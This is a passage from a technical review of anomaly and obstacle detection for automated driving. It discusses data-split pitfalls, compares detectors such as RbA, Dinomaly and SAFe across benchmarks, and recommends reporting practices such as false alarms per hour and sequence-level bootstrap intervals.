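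PatchCore stores features from patches of normal images and scores a new patch by its distance from the most similar stored ones. Genilotti and colleagues say its pixel score is poor because this memory does not account for where in the image a patch was. The way they divided the data could also explain the poor score.

They don't say whether they split the 1,850 frames by scene or by frame. In Roessler's set, which has the same size, each scene is one continuous drive with one anomaly, and consecutive frames are a tenth of a second apart. If the split was by frame, a normal test image would have near-copies in the training set. Training leaves out the images with the anomaly, so these would show a stretch of road that the detector had hardly seen. The detector could then separate normal from anomalous images by recognizing the road, without detecting the object. PatchCore's scores would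 fit this explanation, since it identifies the images that contain an anomaly but not the anomalous pixels.

The results favour a split by scene over a split by frame, but don't prove it. With DeiT-Tiny, a smaller version of DeiT-Small, SSNet's image F1 is 33% at its best threshold. Flagging every image would give an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of test images that are anomalous. The best threshold can't do worse than that, so $\pi$ is at most about 20%. Among all the frames, the share is between 15% and 18%, depending on the source. A split by scene would leave that share roughly unchanged. A split by frame would stay within the 20% limit only if it put no more than about a quarter of the frames into training.

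In either case there are very few anomalies. If each scene has one, as in Roessler's set, the test contains ten at most, and fewer if some scenes were used for training. If a detector finds nine out of ten objects, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

### Why RbA and Dinomaly can't share a ranking

The two AnoVox results are easy to confuse because they use different units. RbA's AP of 0.7 is a percentage, while Dinomaly's 0.66 is a fraction, so Dinomaly's AP is nearly a hundred times higher. The two tests also differ in most other respects.

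| | RbA (2024) | Dinomaly (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Half-metre cubes | Pixels |
| Frames behind the main score | Only those with a visible anomaly | Normal and anomalous |
| Training images | 2,975 frames generated separately, with class labels | Normal frames without class labels, split not stated |
| Pretrained network | Trained further on driving images | Kept fixed |

The test images may be the same, because Roessler's set and the one used for AD4AD have the same number of scenes and frames. If so, the closest figures for RbA are its pixel scores on all frames, which range from 3.5% to 13.7% depending on the training images. Dinomaly's 66% is still far higher, and Dinomaly may well be the better detector. But splitting the data by frame could have raised Dinomaly's score, and the bonnet and the mismatch in traffic probably lowered RbA's. A fair comparison would train both detectors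 on the same drives, separate from the test scenes, and score both in pixels on all ten scenes.

### Results at the end of 2026

In September 2026, Delić and colleagues published a comparison that covers SegmentMeIfYouCan and ISSU. The table gives pixel AP in per cent. The ISSU scores cover the whole image and are for detectors trained on ISSU's own training set.

| Detector | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 | ISSU images | ISSU dashcam clips |
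|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 95.5 | 95.9 | 58.8 | 54.2 |
| RbA | 95.1 | 94.5 | 79.1 | 37.7 |
| UNO | 93.2 | 96.3 | 71.4 | 30.4 |
| EAM | 92.9 | 93.8 | 76.8 | 38.7 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 68.9 | 20.3 | 6.2 |

SegmentMeIfYouCan no longer separates the best detectors. Four of the five are within 3 points of one another on both of its test sets, and RoadObstacle21 has only eight scenes, so SAFe's 0.4-point lead over RbA there means very little. ISSU still separates them, but the order depends on the camera. RbA is 20 points ahead of SAFe on the still images but 16 points behind on the clips, which were recorded with a cheaper camera than the one used for the training images. SAFe uses a newer pretrained network and keeps it fixed, which may help with an unfamiliar camera, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

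Lidar detectors have improved quickly from a low level. On STU's 19 public validation sequences, the best older baseline, an ensemble of networks, has an AP of 6.9%, compared with 35.7% for ReinSeg in November 2026. The 51 test sequences would be a stricter check because their labels are private, so developers can't freely compare variants of their method on them.

None of these scores measures speed. SAFe needs 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 107 metres. ReinSeg needs 46 milliseconds per scan. A paper can also report accuracy from one set-up and speed from another. de Martino and colleagues reach 75 images per second on a small on-board computer with images 640 pixels wide, but their 87.5% on Lost and Found is for images 2,048 pixels wide. They do report accuracy at the smaller size for railway scenes, where shrinking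 the images from 1,792 to 640 pixels reduced the DINOv3 version's AP from 56.8% to 10.6%.

### How to report a result

After setting the threshold on normal drives, the tester should count false alarms on further anomaly-free drives. A rate per hour is easier to judge than a percentage. At ten frames a second, a false-positive rate of 1% per frame means 360 flagged frames an hour. These may come in a few long runs or in hundreds of separate alarms, so the tester should count alarms as well as frames. The drives also have to be long. STU has less than two minutes of anomaly-free driving, and even ten hours without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.3 per hour, at 95% confidence.

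Results for unknown objects, domain shifts and abnormal behaviour should be in separate rows, because an average across them mostly reflects how many cases of each type the benchmark contains.

Size and distance need separate rows too. Bogdoll and colleagues report that RbA's voxel-level AP is 2.3% on big anomalies, 0.6% on medium ones and 0.01% on small ones. Part of that decline is automatic, because small objects fill fewer voxels, which lowers the score for guessing as well. The share of objects found at the fixed threshold doesn't have this problem. The distance rows should extend at least to the car's stopping distance. The evaluation on STU ends at 50 metres, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs more than that to stop.

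Every figure should also have a margin of error, calculated over whole sequences, because STU's 194 million points, for example, come from only 19 largely independent drives. A bootstrap takes this into account:

1. Compute the difference between two detectors separately for each sequence.
2. Draw 19 sequences at random from the 19, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
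4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Zhang and colleagues did this for the camera images added to their lidar detector. AP improved in 16 of the 19 sequences, by 3.1 points on average, with an interval from 1.8 to 4.5. When they pooled all the lidar points, AP rose by 5.65, which is outside that interval. Pooling gives more weight to sequences with many anomalous lidar points, so a few sequences with large or close objects can account for much of the gain. The interval reflects variation between sequences but not between training runs. Including the latter requires training each detector several times and repeating the comparison.
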